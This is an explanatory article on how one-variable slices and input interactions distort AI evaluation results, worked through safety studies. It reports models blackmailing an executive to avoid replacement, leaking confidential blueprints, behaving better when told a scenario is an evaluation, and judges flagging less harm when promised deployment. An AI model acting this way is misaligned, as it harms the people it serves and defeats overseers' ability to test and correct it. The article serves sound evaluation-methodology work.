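# One-variable slices of AI model behaviour, and how interactions between inputs distort them

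## What a one-variable slice shows and where AI reports use it

A one-variable slice is a plot of a system's output against one of its inputs, with every other input held fixed. Modellers in engineering, economics and climate science use these plots to find out which inputs most affect their simulations. People who test AI systems use them too, usually without calling them slices. A safety evaluation might show how changing one sentence in a language model's instructions affects how often it blackmails someone. A study in interpretability, the field that examines the internal workings of neural networks, might show how a behaviour changes when researchers switch off one part of the network. In both cases, the line or pair of bars on the plot covers only one dimension of an input space that has many.

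The line can be accurate and still mislead anyone who takes it to describe the model in general, because the effect of one input often depends on the values of the others. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a plot that holds the other inputs fixed cannot show it.

### Definition

A factor is any input or setting that a tester can vary, such as a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), a tool, or the wording of a question. For a test with k factors, let f(x_1, …, x_k) be the model's scored behaviour when the factors take the values x_1 to x_k.

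Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce blackmail on one run and a refusal on the next. For such a model, f has to be an expected score, which is the average over very many runs. If the score is yes or no, f is a probability. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) take the probability of a harmful choice under one exact prompt and then also average over variants of that prompt, such as paraphrases or a swapped order of the answer options.

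The definition of the score also affects what a slice shows. Jaipersaud and Creager express the usual harmful-action rate as the product of how often the model settles the dilemma and how often those decisions are harmful. In their agentic tests, where Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to act over several steps, low harm rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, and much less from refusals. A falling curve of harmful actions could therefore mean that the model's decisions are harmful less often, or just that it reaches a decision less often.

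Now fix a list of reference values r = (r_1, …, r_k), one for each factor. The slice for factor j is

s_j(t; r) = f(r_1, …, r_{j−1}, t, r_{j+1}, …, r_k),

where t runs over the values of factor j and every other factor stays at its reference value. Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021), in *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, define the same object for fitted statistical models. They call the fixed values the "section point", and they also allow two plotted inputs, which turns the curve into a surface. Notice that r stays in the formula. A different r gives a different function of t, although published plots rarely carry r anywhere near the axis.

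### How a tester makes one

*Ceteris Paribus Plots*, a textbook chapter whose Latin title means "other things equal", describes the method for ordinary predictive models. The analyst chooses one data point and an evenly spaced grid of values over the range of one feature, then puts each value into the data point in turn, runs the model and joins up the predictions. With a language model, the tester follows the same steps but runs the model many times at each grid point, and a person or a program (often another language model) has to score the replies.

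The tester first chooses the reference values, which in practice tend to be whatever the test's default set-up contains, and then the grid, which can easily be too coarse. *TrustMI* (2026), a paper on controlling how far AI assistants trust their users, reports how often attacks succeed at five values of a control strength, α. For the model Qwen 3.5 9B, the success rate was 1.1% at α = −2, 14.3% at 0 and 9.3% at +2. Testing only −2 and 0 would suggest that raising α makes attacks succeed more often, while testing only 0 and +2 would suggest the opposite.

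After sampling and scoring, the tester plots the average at each grid point with an interval for sampling error. These intervals are often wide. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a blackmail scenario in which the system prompt normally gives the model no goal. When the experimenters added a goal that put results over ethics, a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen model blackmailed in 23 of 60 runs, up from 11 of 60. The 95% intervals are about 27% to 51% with the goal and 11% to 30% without it. The rate rose by 20 percentage points, with an interval of about 4 to 36 points, so the goal very probably raised the rate, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

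A 95% interval can exclude zero even when nothing has changed. *ACED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents gather and use causal evidence, includes repeat runs in which the testers changed nothing. On one repeat, GPT-6.1 Sol's fix rate dropped from 50% to 35%, with a 95% interval for the change of −28 to −4 points. If someone had edited a line of the prompt between those two runs, the drop would have looked like an effect of the edit. The other four repeats moved by nine points or less and their intervals all included zero, so this looks like the occasional false positive that 95% intervals allow for. It is still a good reason to run the baseline more than once.

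A grid can have as few as two values, and this is the most common form in AI reports. A bar chart of "baseline" beside "baseline plus one change" is a slice with two points. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) includes an example. All four models in the test inspected safety evidence every time when there was no penalty for looking. With a 60-point penalty, the inspection rate fell to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3.

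### A worked case: the stated chance of an audit

In 2025 Lynch and colleagues reported that frontier models, placed in simulated agentic jobs and faced with deactivation, would blackmail the people deciding whether to deactivate them. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) tests whether the threat of an audit deters this. The experimenters tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and R1 with stated audit probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.95 in the system prompt. Harmful behaviour fell as the stated probability rose, by 18 to 49 percentage points depending on the model. The models' written reasoning also engaged more with the number as it rose, which is some evidence that the number itself influenced their behaviour.

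In the notation above, factor j is the stated probability, t takes five values, and each model has its own curve. Along each curve the experimenters kept the following fixed:

- the model
- the scenario, with its threat of deactivation and its opening for blackmail
- the presentation, which read as a real deployment.

Like any test of this kind, this one also had to fix the wording of the audit sentence, the available tools and the sampling settings, which are all part of r. The left end of the curve is a particular choice too, because telling a model that the chance of an audit is zero differs from not mentioning audits in the prompt.

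The experimenters then tested an "eval-only" condition, in which they told the model outright that the scenario was a behavioural evaluation. Opus 4 behaved almost as it had at baseline. R1's harmful behaviour fell part of the way, and Sonnet 4's fell about as far as it had when the prompt stated a high audit probability. Adding an audit probability to the eval-only prompt may therefore reduce Sonnet 4's harmful behaviour little further. The audit curve measured with the deployment-like prompt is correct for that prompt but would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour under the eval-only prompt.

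The experimenters also varied the stated consequences of the model's actions, telling models that engineers would lose their jobs or that other instances of the agent would be shut down. Neither change made a consistent difference. The models generally acknowledged these harms and went ahead at similar rates.

The sweep describes models from 2025, and newer models may misbehave too rarely for a sweep to be informative. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers in blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios under five kinds of instruction, including monitored and unmonitored conditions. It concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have substantially mitigated the problem in their latest models at the time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For a model that almost never blackmails anyone, the audit curve would stay flat near zero. That would be a good result for the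 scenario, but it wouldn't show whether audits deter misbehaviour.

### Other forms, and some lookalikes

Prompt ablations remove or rewrite one part of a prompt. *Imperative Interference* (2026), which is mainly about how models follow instructions in different languages, removed each of 22 blocks of a system prompt in turn, keeping the other 21 in place. A steering-strength sweep plots behaviour against the multiplier on a vector that researchers add to a model's internal activations. Component ablations remove part of the network itself. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026), removing an early attention block cut the measured response from 0.977 to 0.181 with the test set-up unchanged.

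Plots of score against model size are also one-variable slices, but in a looser sense, because size seldom changes alone. For example, the attack table in *TrustMI* includes OLMo 3 at 7 billion parameters and OLMo 3.1 at 32 billion, so the two models differ in version as well as size.

Three other kinds of display look like slices but measure different things. The first is a breakdown by subgroup, and machine-learning engineers also call a subgroup of test data a "slice". *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds. In the study, language models judged whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe, with and without one extra sentence about what the scores would lead to. Comparing the two prompts gives a two-point slice, and the paper also breaks the results down by type of response. On one benchmark, the judge DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses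 as unsafe without the extra sentence, and 23.3% with a sentence promising wide deployment for high scores. The share for overtly harmful responses was 73.5% without the sentence and barely changed with it. The gap between 33.1% and 73.5% is a difference between subgroups, not a one-variable slice, because the two sets of responses differ in origin, content and much else.

A scatter plot of observed cases also lets everything vary at once. Hurley and colleagues show how this differs from a slice using air-quality data. They plot a model's predicted ozone against wind speed with solar radiation fixed at 250, then overlay only the real observations with solar radiation close to 250. Just one lies near a wind speed of 20. The curve still covers that region, because a model will return an output for any combination of inputs, including ones that hardly ever occur. Doknic and Möller (2022), in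 *FuNNscope*, make a related objection to the way researchers often call pictures of a network's training error "projections". A projection would flatten data points onto a plane, whereas these pictures show the values lying exactly on one plane, as an MRI image shows one plane of a brain.

The last type of curve that resembles a one-variable slice averages over the other inputs instead of fixing them. The best-known example is the partial dependence curve. It has no single set of reference values, so it fails differently from a slice.

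### Why testers use slices

The obvious reason to use one-variable slices is that they take far fewer runs than testing every combination. With ten factors of five values each, slices for all ten through one set of reference values need 41 settings, while testing every combination needs 9,765,625. At 100 runs per setting, that is 4,100 runs against nearly a billion. Testers can use designs between those extremes, but changing one factor at a time is easier to carry out.

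A one-variable slice is also easy to interpret. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues criticise the method but grant that when a modeller moves a single input, any change in the output must come from that input. They add that a simulation is more likely to crash or malfunction the more inputs a modeller moves, which discourages people from moving several. In their review of 280 highly cited papers from across the sciences, 34% varied one input at a time.

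The best reason to vary one input at a time is that it can show what caused a change in behaviour. If two runs differ in one sentence and the behaviour differs by more than chance would explain, the sentence caused the difference. Passively collected chat logs can't establish cause as clearly, however many there are. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which is about investigating odd model behaviour, calls careful manipulation of the prompt or environment "by far our most effective method for hypothesis verification".

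Gupta and colleagues argue that their framing sentence is the only possible explanation for any shift in a judge's verdicts. That is too strong for DeepSeek-R1, a judge they sampled with some randomness, because it could give different verdicts on an unchanged prompt. The causal claim also applies only to the model. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* warns that what-if plots explore a model's responses and do not establish causes in the world the model describes. This limit matters a great deal for a model of patient survival, but less for a safety test, which studies the model's own behaviour.

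A harder problem is that one edit to a prompt can change more than one thing, a caveat that *Why Did My Model Do That?* also raises. A sentence about audits tells a model that it might get caught, but it may also hint that the whole situation is a test. The slice correctly shows that the sentence caused the effect, but not which of the two messages was responsible.

### Interaction in plain words

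Suppose a lamp has a wall switch and a dimmer, and turning up the dimmer brightens the room only when the switch is on. Someone who tested the dimmer with the switch off would correctly plot brightness as a flat line, but would be wrong to conclude that dimmers have no effect on light.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, so their separate effects do not add up to their joint effect. The interaction in the ozone example is milder than the lamp's. When Hurley and colleagues lowered the fixed value of solar radiation from 250 to 150 and then to 50, predicted ozone depended less on wind each time. Interactions also occur among the parts of an AI system. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes one-factor-at-a-time ablation as the design that takes the fewest resources, but points out that if two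 components help only in combination, testing each one alone will not reveal it.

The experiment on safety evidence has an interaction of this sort because the inspection rate cannot exceed 100%. When the evidence was free, every model inspected it every time, so a slice for a framing that stressed obligation could only stay flat or fall. When inspection had a cost, the same framing restored some of the lost inspections in some of the models.

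## Interactions and what slices leave undetermined

With two factors, a tester can plot one slice for each through the same reference point. Together the slices cover a cross in the plane of possible settings. How well the tester can predict the rest of the plane from this cross depends on whether the factors interact.

### The decomposition around a reference point

Let a and b be the values of the two factors, and r_1 and r_2 their reference values. For any function f,

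f(a, b) = f(r_1, r_2) + [f(a, r_2) − f(r_1, r_2)] + [f(r_1, b) − f(r_1, r_2)] + I(a, b).

The term f(r_1, r_2) is the baseline. Each bracket is a slice with the baseline subtracted: how far the output moves when a alone changes, and how far it moves when b alone changes. I(a, b) is the remainder, and rearranging gives

I(a, b) = f(a, b) − f(a, r_2) − f(r_1, b) + f(r_1, r_2).

Mathematicians call this the anchored decomposition, with the reference point as the anchor. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces it back at least to work by Sobol' in 1969.

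The four terms of I cancel when a = r_1 or b = r_2, so I is zero everywhere on both slices, whatever its values elsewhere. Adding c(a − r_1)(b − r_2) to f, for any nonzero number c, changes f at every point off the slices but leaves both slices unchanged. More runs along the slices shrink their error bars but don't constrain c.

If f is a rate, it must lie between 0% and 100%, but that often rules out very little. Suppose the baseline rate of some bad behaviour is 5%, factor A alone raises it to 10%, and factor B alone raises it to 15%. Adding both effects to the baseline gives a predicted rate of 20% when both factors are present. But the slices are compatible with any rate from 0% to 100%, so the interaction I could be anything from −20 to +80 percentage points.

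The good news is that slices are all a tester needs if f is additive, meaning that f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) for some functions g and h. Adding up the slices then gives

f(a, r_2) + f(r_1, b) − f(r_1, r_2) = g(a) + h(r_2) + g(r_1) + h(b) − g(r_1) − h(r_2) = g(a) + h(b),

which is f itself. This works for every choice of r_1 and r_2, so for an additive model the reference values don't matter. But two slices through one point can't show whether f is additive. For that, the tester needs at least one measurement off the cross.

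The simplest non-additive function is f(a, b) = ab. With both reference values at 0, the slices are f(a, 0) = 0 and f(0, b) = 0. Both are flat, so neither input appears to have an effect. With both reference values at 1, the slices are f(a, 1) = a and f(1, b) = b, each with slope 1. At the point (3, 3), the true value is 9. Adding the change along each slice to the value at the reference point predicts 0 from (0, 0) and 5 from (1, 1).

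The slice for a has slope r_2, the value at which the tester happened to hold b. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues work out a slightly more general case, f = β_1·a + β_2·b + β_12·ab, in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024). The slice for a then has slope β_1 + β_12·r_2. If β_1 and β_12 have opposite signs, some value of r_2 makes the slice flat, and the slope changes sign as r_2 passes that value.

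The number of untested combinations grows quickly as factors are added. For d two-valued factors, f is a list of 2^d numbers, one for each combination. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline tests d + 1 of them. For ten factors, that is 11 of 1,024. The prompt ablation described earlier, which removed each of 22 blocks of a system prompt in turn, tests 23 of 4,194,304. Testing every pair of factors as well would still miss effects that appear only when three factors change together.

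These counts may make the problem look worse than it is, since a model with 4 million combinations could still be close to additive. The tests described later give mixed results on whether language models are close to additive.

### Main effects defined by averaging

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) also splits f into a constant, a term for each input and a remainder, but it averages over inputs where the anchored decomposition holds them fixed. The constant is the average of f over all inputs. The main effect of a, at each value of a, is the average of f as b varies over its usual range, minus the constant. The interaction is again the remainder.

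The terms of both decompositions add up to f exactly, but the two can attribute different amounts of f to interactions. When the inputs vary independently, the variance of f is the sum of the variances of the functional ANOVA terms, so an analyst can report what share of the variation comes from interactions. The anchored version doesn't split the variance this way, but according to *Clustering based Multiple Anchors High-Dimensional Model Representation* (2023), it takes much less computing.

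Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two agree if the inputs vary independently, the reference point is at their means, and f is multilinear, meaning it is a straight line in each input while the others stay fixed. If f is linear, with no product terms, the inputs don't need to be independent, provided that the averages ignore the dependence between them. For example, the function ab is multilinear. If a and b each vary uniformly and independently between 0 and 2, their means are 1, and the main effect of a is a − 1, the same as the slice through b = 1 with its baseline subtracted.

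The assumption that f is multilinear matters. Take f = ab², with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. The slice for a at b = 0, the mean of b, is flat, but the average of b² is 1/3, so the main effect of a has slope 1/3. A function of two-valued factors can always be written in multilinear form, but the mean may be impossible to test. If a sentence about audits appears in half the prompts, and its absence and presence are coded as 0 and 1, the factor's mean is one half. No prompt can have that value, because the sentence is either present or absent.

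The share of variance due to interaction also depends on the range of the inputs. For the function ab with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. For the same function with both inputs uniform between 0 and 2, each main effect has variance 1/3 and the interaction has variance 1/9, so the interaction's share is about 14%. A claim that "interactions explain 14% of the variance" therefore applies only to a particular model and distribution of inputs.

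### Four forms of interaction

Most AI tests compare two values of a factor, present and absent, so the two-by-two case deserves a closer look. Write p_00 for the rate with neither factor, p_10 with A only, p_01 with B only and p_11 with both. The interaction contrast is

p_11 − p_10 − p_01 + p_00 = (p_11 − p_01) − (p_10 − p_00),

which is the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent. Exchanging A and B leaves it unchanged, as *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* points out. So if B changes the effect of A by 30 points, A changes the effect of B by 30 points too.

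The table gives invented rates for four common forms of interaction. Effects and contrasts are in percentage points.

| Form | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Effect of A without B | Effect of A with B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating (both needed) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 60% | 0 | +58 | +58 |
| Substitution (either suffices) | 2% | 60% | 60% | 60% | +58 | 0 | −58 |
| Magnification | 5% | 10% | 15% | 50% | +5 | +35 | +30 |
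| Reversal of sign | 20% | 50% | 60% | 30% | +30 | −30 | −60 |

The effect a tester measures depends on the starting point. Many evaluations start from a plain set-up and add one thing at a time. Under gating, this hides both factors completely, because each slice is flat at 2% and the combination that produces 60% is never tested. Under substitution, it exaggerates their combined effect, because each factor appears to add 58 points, and adding both to the 2% baseline gives an impossible rate of 118%.

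Ablations start from the full set-up and remove one factor at a time, which reverses the errors that gating and substitution cause when factors are added one at a time. Under gating, removing either factor cuts the rate by 58 points, so the two effects sum to 116 points although the total effect is only 58. Under substitution, removing either factor alone does nothing, and a careless reader might conclude that neither matters.

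The same thing happens inside a network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a hypothetical component C that depends on two others, A and B. Researchers can corrupt components one at a time in a normal run, or restore them one at a time in a corrupted run. If C needs both A and B, corrupting either one affects C, but restoring only one does not. If C needs only one of them, restoring either one affects C, but corrupting only one does not. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these AND and OR gates, add an "ADDER" gate for effects that sum, and argue that researchers need to test in both directions to tell the three apart. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

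When B magnifies the effect of A, a slice from the plain set-up shows the right direction but badly underestimates the size. It shows 5 points, but the effect is 35 when B is present. A slice from the full set-up overstates the effect of A alone by the same factor of seven.

Reversal is the most dangerous form because a slice gives the wrong direction for half of the settings. Someone who tested A without B would report that A raises the rate by 30 points and might recommend removing it, but when B is present, removing A would double the rate from 30% to 60%. A reversal can also affect only one of the two factors. If the rate is 10% with neither factor, 70% with A alone, 40% with B alone and 60% with both, A raises the rate whether or not B is present, while B raises it without A and lowers it with A.

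Averaging over B hides the effect of A in the reversal case. If B is present in a share w of cases, independently of A, the main effect of A is its effect without B plus w times the interaction contrast. With w = 0.5, the reversal row gives a main effect of 30 − 0.5 × 60 = 0, although A raises the rate by 30 points without B and lowers it by 30 points with B. Under statisticians' principle of marginality, an analyst should not in general test or interpret the main effect of either of two interacting factors by itself. The principle also rules out including an interaction in a statistical model while dropping the main effects that belong to it. The main effect of zero correctly describes only how the overall rate would change if someone added A everywhere and B stayed in exactly half of the cases.

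The contrast alone doesn't determine the form of an interaction either. Suppose A is a temptation that causes the behaviour and B is a warning that stops it. The rates might be 2% with neither, 60% with A only, 2% with B only and 2% with both. The contrast is −58, exactly as for substitution, but here B blocks A instead of replacing it. The individual rates distinguish the two cases, because the rate with B present is 2% here and 60% under substitution, with or without A.

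Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, finds the same ambiguity in standard measures of interaction for ordinary predictive models. In a test on functions with known structure, interaction values alone never distinguished substitution from gating. A method that also measured the effect of the remaining inputs identified the two correctly about three quarters of the time. For a two-by-two test of an AI model, printing all four rates is an easier remedy.

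### The same data on different scales

So far, effects have been differences in percentage points. On another scale, the same four rates can have a different interaction or none.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs, and two factors each multiply the odds of misbehaviour by 20. If p is the misbehaviour rate, the odds are p/(1 − p), so they start at about 0.001. Either factor alone raises them to 0.02, a rate of 2%. Both together raise them to 0.4, a rate of 29%.

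This interaction is large in percentage points. Adding up the slices predicts a rate of just under 4% with both factors present, and the actual rate is about 25 points higher, which is the interaction contrast. In log-odds there is no interaction, because each factor adds log 20, or about 3.0, whether or not the other is present.

The base rate even determines the sign of the interaction. If the same two factors each multiply the odds by 20 from a base rate of 50%, the rates are 50%, 95.2%, 95.2% and 99.8%, and the contrast is about −41 points. The factors look like substitutes only because the rate had little room left to rise. The models in the earlier example that already inspected free safety evidence every time were at the same kind of ceiling.

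The sign of an interaction can differ between scales in real data too. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had exposure to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. The contrast is +3.0 percentage points, so the joint effect is more than the sum of the separate effects. As ratios, smoking multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1. The product of these is 53, but the two together multiply the risk by only 41, so the joint effect is less than the product of the separate effects.

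VanderWeele and Knol add that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. Without a named scale, "A and B interact" therefore means little more than that A and B both have an effect.

Some interactions survive a change of scale. If A raises the rate when B is absent and lowers it when B is present, the same is true of the log-odds, the logarithm of the rate and any other increasing function of the rate, because an increasing function keeps values in the same order. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule that, on a plot with one line for each value of the second factor, some increasing change of scale will remove an interaction if and only if the lines don't cross.

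That rule needs a qualification for exact ties. In the gating row of the table, three of the rates are 2%. On any increasing scale those three stay equal and the fourth stays higher, so the contrast stays positive. The interaction in pure substitution also remains on any increasing scale. Measured rates are never exactly tied, and if each factor alone gave 2.5% instead of 2%, some strange increasing scale would remove the interaction. Log-odds would not remove it, because an additive model in log-odds would predict about 3% with both factors present, far below the 60% in the table.

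With graded scores, such as harmfulness from 0 to 10, rescaling the individual scores can change which of two averages is higher. Two replies scored 0 and 10 have a higher average than two replies both scored 4, but a lower average after taking the square root of each score. So an order-preserving rescaling of the individual scores can remove a reversal in average scores, although the same rescaling applied to the averages cannot.

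### Choosing a scale

Percentage points are the right scale for estimating how much harm to expect, because the expected number of bad outcomes is the rate times the number of runs. In the example that starts from 0.1%, removing factor A prevents about 19,000 bad outcomes per million runs if B is absent and about 266,000 if B is present. A report that gave only the odds ratio, which is 20 in both cases, would not show why the deployments with B should be dealt with first.

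VanderWeele and Knol make this argument with asbestos. Exposure adds 5.6 cases of lung cancer per 1,000 non-smokers and 35.5 per 1,000 smokers, so removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. The risk ratios are 6.1 for non-smokers and 4.7 for smokers, so using them to set priorities would wrongly put non-smokers first.

Log-odds are often the better scale for studying how the factors produce the behaviour, at least for a choice between two words. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, builds its output by adding up the contributions of many components. The sum sets a score called a logit for each possible next word, and the difference between two logits is the log-odds of one word against the other. A component can easily add a fixed amount to that difference, but not a fixed number of percentage points to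 a probability, because the same +2 on a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the baseline. They report that most effects of their interventions are additive in logits, though not all, since some components respond to the output of earlier ones.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested additivity. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it agreed with various statements, and varied both the number of example answers in the prompt and the strength of a steering vector. A model in which the two contributions add in log-odds predicted the probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. Plotted as probabilities, the same results have a sharp boundary, where a small change in one factor flips the answer only if the other is near the right value. This looks like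 a strong interaction, but it disappears when the results are plotted in log-odds.

This is good evidence for using log-odds on yes-or-no answers, within a moderate range of steering strengths. It is weaker evidence for using them on something like blackmail, which takes many words and several decisions. Suppose a model has to notice an opportunity and then decide to use it. Factor A raises the chance of noticing from 10% to 50%, and factor B raises the chance of acting, once the model has noticed, from 10% to 50%. The model then acts 1% of the time with neither factor, 5% with either one alone, and 25% with both. Each factor multiplies the rate by 5, so there is no interaction in the logarithm of the rate, but a small one remains in log-odds. *Annual Research Review*, an article on how neurodevelopmental disorders arise, recommends ratios for the same reason when one cause acts at an early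 stage and another at a later one.

A model's good fit does not establish the mechanism behind the data. The explanatory paper for *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines, warns that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism. Four rates are so little data that many different processes could produce them.

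VanderWeele and Knol note that additive contrasts, measured in percentage points, can still sometimes reveal cases in which the outcome needs both factors. In the example with rates of 0.1%, 2%, 2% and 29%, suppose we fix the random seed of each run, so that every run has a definite outcome under each of the four set-ups. Then 29% of runs go wrong with both factors, 2% with A alone and 2% with B alone. At most 4% of runs therefore go wrong with either factor by itself, so in at least 25% the model misbehaves with both factors but would behave well with only one, even though the factors don't interact in log-odds.

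VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, which few researchers do. They cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals, of which 61% assessed some form of interaction but only one reported an additive measure. Log-odds are also impractical for many safety tests, because a model often misbehaves in none of the runs and the log-odds of an observed rate of zero are minus infinity. If testers publish the four counts and the number of runs behind each, readers can calculate the percentage-point contrast and judge whether the data can support one in log-odds.

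## Choosing the values at which the other inputs are held

In experiments reported in 2025, Lynch and colleagues found that a threat of replacement led some models to blackmail but not others, depending on what else the prompt contained. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the study, which covered 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI system that managed email for a fictional company. Some of the emails showed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair, which Alex could use to blackmail him.

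The experimenters varied two factors. The first was a threat, in which emails revealed that the company would replace Alex with a new model later that day. The second was a goal conflict, in which the system prompt told Alex to serve American interests while the emails showed the company moving towards a more global outlook. They ran each condition 100 times per model.

### Blackmail with and without a goal conflict

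Three of the models show how much the second factor can matter.

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 86% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | about 0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | 1% | 65% |

Suppose a tester had studied the threat without the goal conflict. The slice would rise by 86 points for Opus 4 and stay flat for GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and the tester might reasonably report that the latter two don't resort to blackmail when faced with replacement. But both did in most runs when the prompt also included the goal conflict.

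These models are old, and *From 8B to Frontier* found rates of 0% to 1% for their recent successors, so the table is useful mainly as an example of how a reference value works.

The table has no column for the goal conflict alone because the study's main text doesn't give the blackmail rate for that condition. The study's conflict-only result comes from a different scenario, in which a supposed rival company asks Alex for confidential blueprints. With a goal conflict and no threat, Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 57% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 99% and Sonnet 3.7 in 4%.

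Those numbers don't belong in the empty column, because some models evidently leak documents much more readily than they blackmail. Qwen3-235B leaked documents in 76% of runs with the conflict alone, but blackmailed Kyle in only 9% with both factors present. Llama 4 Maverick leaked in 44% and blackmailed in about 0%.

The interaction depends on the missing rate, c, which is the percentage of runs in which the goal conflict alone produces blackmail. For Opus 4, the interaction contrast is 96 − 86 − c + 0, or 10 − c points, so it can't be more than +10 and is negative if c is above 10%. For GPT-4.1, the contrast is about 80 − c, which could be anything from −20 to +80. The three published rates show that the goal conflict has a large effect on GPT-4.1 when the threat is present, but not whether it would have that effect without the threat.

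### The complete two-by-two on smaller models

A 2026 post, *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, gives all four rates for three smaller models. The experimenters ran the same blackmail scenario 100 times per condition at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words) and used GPT-4o to classify the replies.

| Model | Neither | Conflict only | Threat only | Both | Interaction contrast (points) |
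|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 28% | +27 |
| Ministral 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | +18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | +3 |

When neither factor is present, Gemma's rate is 0%. Adding only the conflict leaves it at 0%, and adding only the threat raises it to 1%. Both slices are nearly flat, and summing the two effects predicts a rate of 1% when both factors are present.

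From the "both" corner, removing the threat lowers the blackmail rate from 28% to 0%, and removing the conflict lowers it to 1%. A tester who started there would conclude that each factor was responsible for nearly all of the blackmail, while one who started from the corner with neither factor would conclude that neither had any effect. They would disagree even though they used the same model and scenario and made no measurement errors.

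This is the gating pattern from the table of invented rates, and for Gemma the effect is too large to be explained by chance. The 95% interval for 28 out of 100 runs is about 20% to 37%, while a true rate above about 4% would rarely give zero in 100. Even if both single-factor rates were 4%, their sum would be 8%, well below the interval's lower end of 20%. Llama's three cases of blackmail are too few to estimate the size of its interaction with any precision.

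Some models blackmail without both factors. *From 8B to Frontier* reports that DeepSeek Chat blackmailed in 24% of runs with the threat alone and 72% with the threat and the conflict, and that Opus 4 hardly needed the conflict. Gemma's flat slices would have predicted either model's behaviour poorly.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Adding a factor to a neutral case tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while removing it from a case where the behaviour already occurs tests whether it is necessary. In the notation of the two-by-two, the first test measures p_10 − p_00 and the second measures p_11 − p_01, so the results differ by the interaction contrast.

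When behaviour is measured as a rate, sufficiency and necessity are matters of degree. The threat was nearly sufficient for blackmail by Opus 4, since it raised the rate from 0% to 86% without a goal conflict. The goal conflict was hardly necessary, since removing it only lowered the rate from 96% to 86%. For GPT-4.1, the threat wasn't sufficient and the goal conflict was necessary. For Gemma, neither factor was sufficient and both were necessary.

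In its summary, Anthropic describes threats and goal conflicts as each sufficient to trigger misaligned behaviour. Each was sufficient in some cases. Some models blackmailed Kyle with the threat alone, and every model leaked documents at least occasionally with the conflict alone. But these results don't show that each factor is sufficient for every model or every kind of harm.

The same distinction applies to experiments on a network's components, where researchers patch (copy) an internal value from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron later combines the two words and produces "Prize". Corrupting the output of either component breaks the completion, so both are necessary.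 But in a corrupted run, restoring the neuron's output alone is enough to recover the completion, because that output already incorporates what the head copied. A component can therefore pass a test of sufficiency just because it comes last in the chain.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) puts this in a formula. The effect of patching a component depends on the difference between its values in the donor and receiving runs, while the effect of removing it depends only on its value in the receiving run. Suppose the value is 5 in the donor run and 0 in the receiving run. Patching the component could change the output a lot, but removing it changes nothing because its value is already 0. If the value is 5 in both runs, patching has no effect, but removal could have a large one. Without further assumptions, the size of one effect doesn't limit the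 size of the other.

A tester who has the capacity for more runs should therefore run slices from both corners. With ten two-valued factors, that takes 22 settings instead of 11. If a factor has very different effects at the two corners, it interacts with at least one other factor. If its effects are similar, an interaction is less likely but could still appear at one of the 1,002 untested combinations.

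### What "absent" means

The experimenters had to construct the "neither" corner. In the 2025 experiments, the no-threat condition included emails stating very clearly that the company would not replace the model, whatever happened to its strategy, rather than simply leaving replacement unmentioned.

So the threat factor has at least three natural values: an announced replacement, silence, and a promise that Alex will stay. A slice from the promise to the announcement leaves out silence. The promise might make a model behave more calmly than silence would, or it might introduce the idea of replacement. The stated audit probability of zero in the audit experiment had the same ambiguity.

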